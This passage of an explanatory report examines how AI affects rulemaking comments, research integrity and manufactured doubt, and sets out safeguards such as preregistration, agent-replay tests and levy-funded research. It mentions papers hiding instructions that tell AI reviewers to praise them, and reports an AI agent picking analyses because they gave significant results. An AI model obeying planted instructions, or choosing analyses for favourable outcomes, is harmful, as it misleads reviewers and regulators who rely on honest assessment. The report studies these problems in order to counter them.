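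The legal risk arises because agencies must give reasons for their decisions. Former federal officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules that relied on AI, since people generally cannot see how current systems reach their conclusions. Elizabeth Skerry of Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, suggests that an agency may have to explain to a court how staff prompted the tool, supervised it and checked its answers (Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*). In October 2025 another group, Student Defense, sued to make the government disclose how much it was using AI in rulemaking. The group believes the Education Department used AI to review and answer comments.

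Checking the tool's work has limits. If staff read 300 letters that the software had classed as repetitive and found nothing new, they could be about 95% confident that it had misfiled fewer than 1% of the letters. But 1% of 20,000 letters is 200, and one of those might contain an engineering objection that decides a court case. Campaigns could also tailor their letters to the software. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. An agency can easily remove invisible text, but an argument worded to influence a particular model is harder to spot.

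### Protecting the research record

*Preregistration* means that researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, which makes a specification search easier to notice. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome first, only two of 25 did. Better standard care may explain part of the drop, because it leaves a new treatment less room to improve on the old one.

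Reporting every result is the defence against biased production of research. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's files on 12 antidepressants with the published journals. The regulator had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded.

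Since March 2021, the European Union has required companies to notify its food-safety agency of the studies they commission to support an application. AI does little to weaken this rule for laboratory experiments, which need staff, equipment and often an outside contractor who must also notify the agency. The rule is much harder to enforce for analyses of existing data, because unreported analyses run on a laptop leave no trace outside the company.

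Preregistration has the same weakness. It works best when the data don't exist yet, because an agent with access to existing data, such as a public health survey, can try hundreds of analyses and then "preregister" the one that gave the desired result. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to restore some of the lost protection.

Researchers who use language models to label data, for example to judge from food diaries whether people ate less, can reword the request until they get the labels they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers choose their method using current models, then register it with a list of acceptable future models. They run the real analysis on the first acceptable model released afterwards. They can't tune their wording to that model because it doesn't exist when they register the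 method.

To test this, Thomas and colleagues tried 11 set-ups on 20 models with two questions whose answers they knew. One was how many peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were AI-written, and the right answer was presumably none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, and the right answer was half the time. When a set-up produced a false effect of at least three percentage points on one model, the effect did not recur on the next model in about 73% of cases. When they then followed their own protocol, six of the seven false effects disappeared on the first new model.

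That still leaves about a quarter of false effects surviving. If a sponsor had five unrelated false effects, each with a 27% chance of surviving, there would be a 79% chance that at least one survived. Readers could notice the failures if all five plans were public, but some registers keep a plan private until its author releases it.

Gunsilius and colleagues test whether an AI agent chose its analysis because it gave a favourable result. The test relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can repeat its work with no memory of the first attempt. After the agent reports an analysis, they run that analysis on many smaller samples of the data and note where the result looks favourable. They then reset the agent, give it all the samples and record how often it picks the same analysis again. If it does so mainly on samples where the result looks favourable, it was probably choosing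 the analysis for its result.

Gunsilius and colleagues' correction multiplies the reported p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, by a selection ratio. This ratio is how often the agent picks the analysis on favourable samples divided by how often it picks it overall. By Bayes' rule, the multiplication accounts for the agent's selection. In one application, the model GPT-6-Luna tried to restrain its search but still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. At a ratio of that size, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07, above the usual 5% significance threshold. In simulations, the method reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

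The method assumes that the researcher chose the instructions without looking at the data and didn't revise them afterwards. A sponsor who reruns the agent with new instructions until it produces a useful result violates that assumption, and the correction wouldn't account for the repeated attempts. An outside checker would also need the same model, instructions and data, so the sponsor would have to cooperate.

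An agency can get around this by running its own agents with opposing beliefs, as Miao and colleagues did. For about $270, it could commission 160 analyses of the data behind a sponsor's claim. If half of them reached the opposite conclusion, it would know that the claim depended on the analyst's choices. It could do this for any study with public data, without having to find out whether the sponsor had used AI.

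### Research funded by levies

AI agents can't re-analyse measurements that nobody has made, and a shortage of independent measurements held back the critics of leaded petrol. A levy on an industry can pay for independent measurements without letting the industry choose the studies or scientists. The University of Bath's *How corporations influence science, and why they do it* cites examples in Italy, California and Thailand.

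Italy takes 5% of what drug companies spend on promotion and uses part of it for independent research on medicines. California voters added 25 cents to the tax on a packet of cigarettes in 1988 and reserved 5% of the revenue for research. Thailand adds 2% to its taxes on tobacco and alcohol, though most of that money goes to health campaigns.

The Bath researchers think levies are probably the most effective and sustainable solution. This judgement is plausible but isn't a measured result. A levy needs political protection. In the 1990s California's legislature diverted some of the research money to medical care, and health campaigners had to sue. A levy's income also shrinks as sales fall, as with the tobacco settlement. The money would be better spent on a few large studies than on many small ones, for the reasons Weatherall and colleagues gave.

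A joint fund has worked in at least one dispute. The Health Effects Institute gets about half its core funding from car and engine makers and half from the EPA. In the 1990s, industry groups demanded the raw data behind two studies that linked air pollution to early death. The researchers gave their data to the institute. Its own team, which the industry groups had not chosen, published a re-analysis in 2000 that largely confirmed the findings.

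### Correcting beliefs

Psychologists have tried to protect people from misleading claims by warning them in advance. In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this with a petition that claimed 31,000 American scientists rejected human-caused global warming. When participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, their estimate of that agreement rose by about 20 percentage points. Among participants who then saw the petition, estimates barely rose overall. A general warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about 6.5 points of the gain, and a warning that explained what was wrong with this petition preserved about 13.

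The protection people get from warnings about manipulation fades. In 2025 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with more than 11,000 people, in which written and video warnings could still work after a month and reminders made them last longer. Warnings can also make people more distrustful in general. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham re-analysed studies of games that teach players to spot manipulation and found that the players had become more suspicious of true news as well as false, which would help a company that wants people to doubt the evidence against it.

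Conversations with AI have had longer-lasting effects. In a 2024 study of 2,190 Americans, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. By contrast, AI's effect on political opinions had mostly disappeared after five to ten months, though the longer wait may explain some of the difference.

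Manufactured doubt is harder to correct than a conspiracy theory because it often consists of true findings, so the chatbot would have to explain what the sponsor left out. This could help, as the simple reminder about missing numbers did in Enke's experiment. An agency could have a language model list the relevant studies that each submission omits, and give the list to the officials reviewing the submission. Among the wider public, few people choose to talk to a chatbot meant to correct or persuade them.

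### Do measures that ignore AI last longer?

Measures that don't need to detect AI should last longer, because better models won't make them obsolete. The table puts them first.

| Measure | Must it detect AI? | How AI affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Levy-funded measurements | No | Cheaper analysis, but collecting data still costs money |
| Full reporting of experiments | No | Little change |
| Advance warnings and corrections | No | Better corrections, but also better persuasion by sponsors |
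| Confirming commenters' names | No | Invented people can answer emails |
| Disclosure of funding and clients | No | Less money changes hands |
| Preregistration | No | An agent can search existing data before registering |
| Replaying an agent's choices | It must know that an agent did the work | Possible only because the analyst is software |
| Labels and hidden marks | Yes, unless the user admits it | Human editing removes the duty to label |
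| Tests that keep out bots | Yes | Software already passes them |

The record partly supports the idea that safeguards hold up better if they don't try to detect AI. The bot tests recommended in 2021 were failing by 2024, while asking people whether they had sent the comments filed under their names exposed false attributions in both 2017 and 2025. But AI also weakens preregistration and funding statements, which don't try to detect it. Preregistration relied on analysis being slow, and funding statements relied on sponsors having to pay somebody. A better guide is whether a measure relies on the slowness or expense of work that AI now does quickly or cheaply.

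By that standard, independent measurement is the safest protection, because somebody still has to collect physical evidence such as blood samples, but it is also the slowest. The main analysis of the US survey of lead in blood was published seven years after the survey began. An air board that votes next month can't wait for such a survey, but it can telephone a random sample of the people who supposedly wrote to it.
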